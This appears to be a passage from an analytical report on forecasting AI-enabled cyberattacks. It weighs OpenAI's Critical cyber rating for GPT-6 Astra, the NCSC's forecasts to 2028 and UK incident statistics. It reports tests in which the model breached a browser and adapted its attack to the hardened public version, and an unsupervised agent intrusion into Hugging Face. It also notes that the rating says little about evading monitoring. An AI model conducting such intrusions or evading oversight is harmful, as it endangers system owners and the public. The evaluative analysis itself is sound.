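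GPT-6 Astra had already become the first OpenAI model to receive the rating. Gooding describes a test in which it attacked a web browser with up to 64 other agents, while experts could supervise but not suggest ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours. Investigators then discovered that the test version lacked some of the public version's protections, and the model adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. The second success is much stronger evidence that the model can breach a hardened target than the first, which would have been doubtful evidence on its own.

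Irregular found that the model had no success against fully hardened targets. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the Elite band contained only seven challenges, according to Gooding. Failing all seven is compatible with a true success rate of up to 41%.

As Gooding describes them, neither criterion requires anyone to be defending the target. A model can therefore be rated Critical without evidence that it could get past a security team that responds to the attack. OpenAI might reasonably prefer this, because requiring such evidence could trigger safeguards too late. But it makes the rating better evidence of whether a model can break into hardened systems than of whether it can evade monitoring.

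Murray and colleagues criticise thresholds in general because they don't measure risk, and so can't show whether safeguards reduce it enough. In their formula, a Critical rating mostly reflects *P*, the chance of success. Restrictions on who can use the model mostly affect *N* and *A*, the numbers of attackers and attempts. According to Thesis9, OpenAI limits the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra to approved security users and monitors what they do. An open-weight model with the same abilities would qualify for the same rating but could pose a far greater risk.

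### What the NCSC expects by 2028

The NCSC bases its forecasts on its analysts' judgement. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, its assessment of the period to 2028, explains that the analysts combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. The agency can therefore use evidence that nobody outside government has, but outsiders can't check its reasoning as they can check a formula.

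The NCSC's main forecast is that a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure using AI-powered malware is "highly likely" by 2028 (The Straits Times, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, 2026). The agency also considers it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by then, and "almost certain" that AI will act as a force multiplier (Constantin, *NCSC annual review*, 2026). In June, Horne called it highly likely that attackers would use AI against known flaws in old infrastructure technology by 2028 (ITPro, *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*).

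On the standard scale used in British intelligence work, "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" means 95% or more. Headlines that Britain "will face" or "must expect" an attack are therefore too strong, since the forecast leaves perhaps a 10% to 20% chance of no attack. The date is also imprecise, because 2028 starts 14 months after November 2026 and ends 26 months after it, though the agency's own warning of attacks "within two years" suggests the later date.

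Such an attack can be likely even if physical damage is unlikely. In the lower estimate of the worked example, an attacker has a 3.6% chance of completing the first three steps and taking over an operator's office network undetected. Across 100 independent targets, the chance of at least one such takeover is 97%, while the chance of at least one physical effect is 10%. For example, ransomware on a water company's billing computers could fulfil the NCSC's forecast without affecting the water.

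An earlier forecast gives some idea of the agency's record. In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish were "unlikely" by 2027, and that skilled people would still have to be involved. The spying campaign that Anthropic detected four months later was consistent with this, because people still made the main decisions. No person directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so that attack counts against the forecast if it was "advanced" in the agency's sense. On the standard scale, "unlikely" means a chance of about 25% to 35%, so one such event wouldn't prove the forecast unreasonable, but it does suggest that the agency expected slower progress.

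The same assessment was more accurate about how attackers would use AI. It predicted that AI would increase the volume of attacks mainly by improving existing techniques, and that criminals would adapt AI tools meant for legitimate security testing. The NCSC described both in November 2026.

The NCSC's incident figures could provide a better test of its new forecasts. Constantin reports that the agency received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to 31 August 2026, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. That year ended just before the NCSC began to see a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, so the figures are a useful baseline. The next annual count will show whether serious incidents have increased, but it would be much more informative if the NCSC also published how many involved AI.
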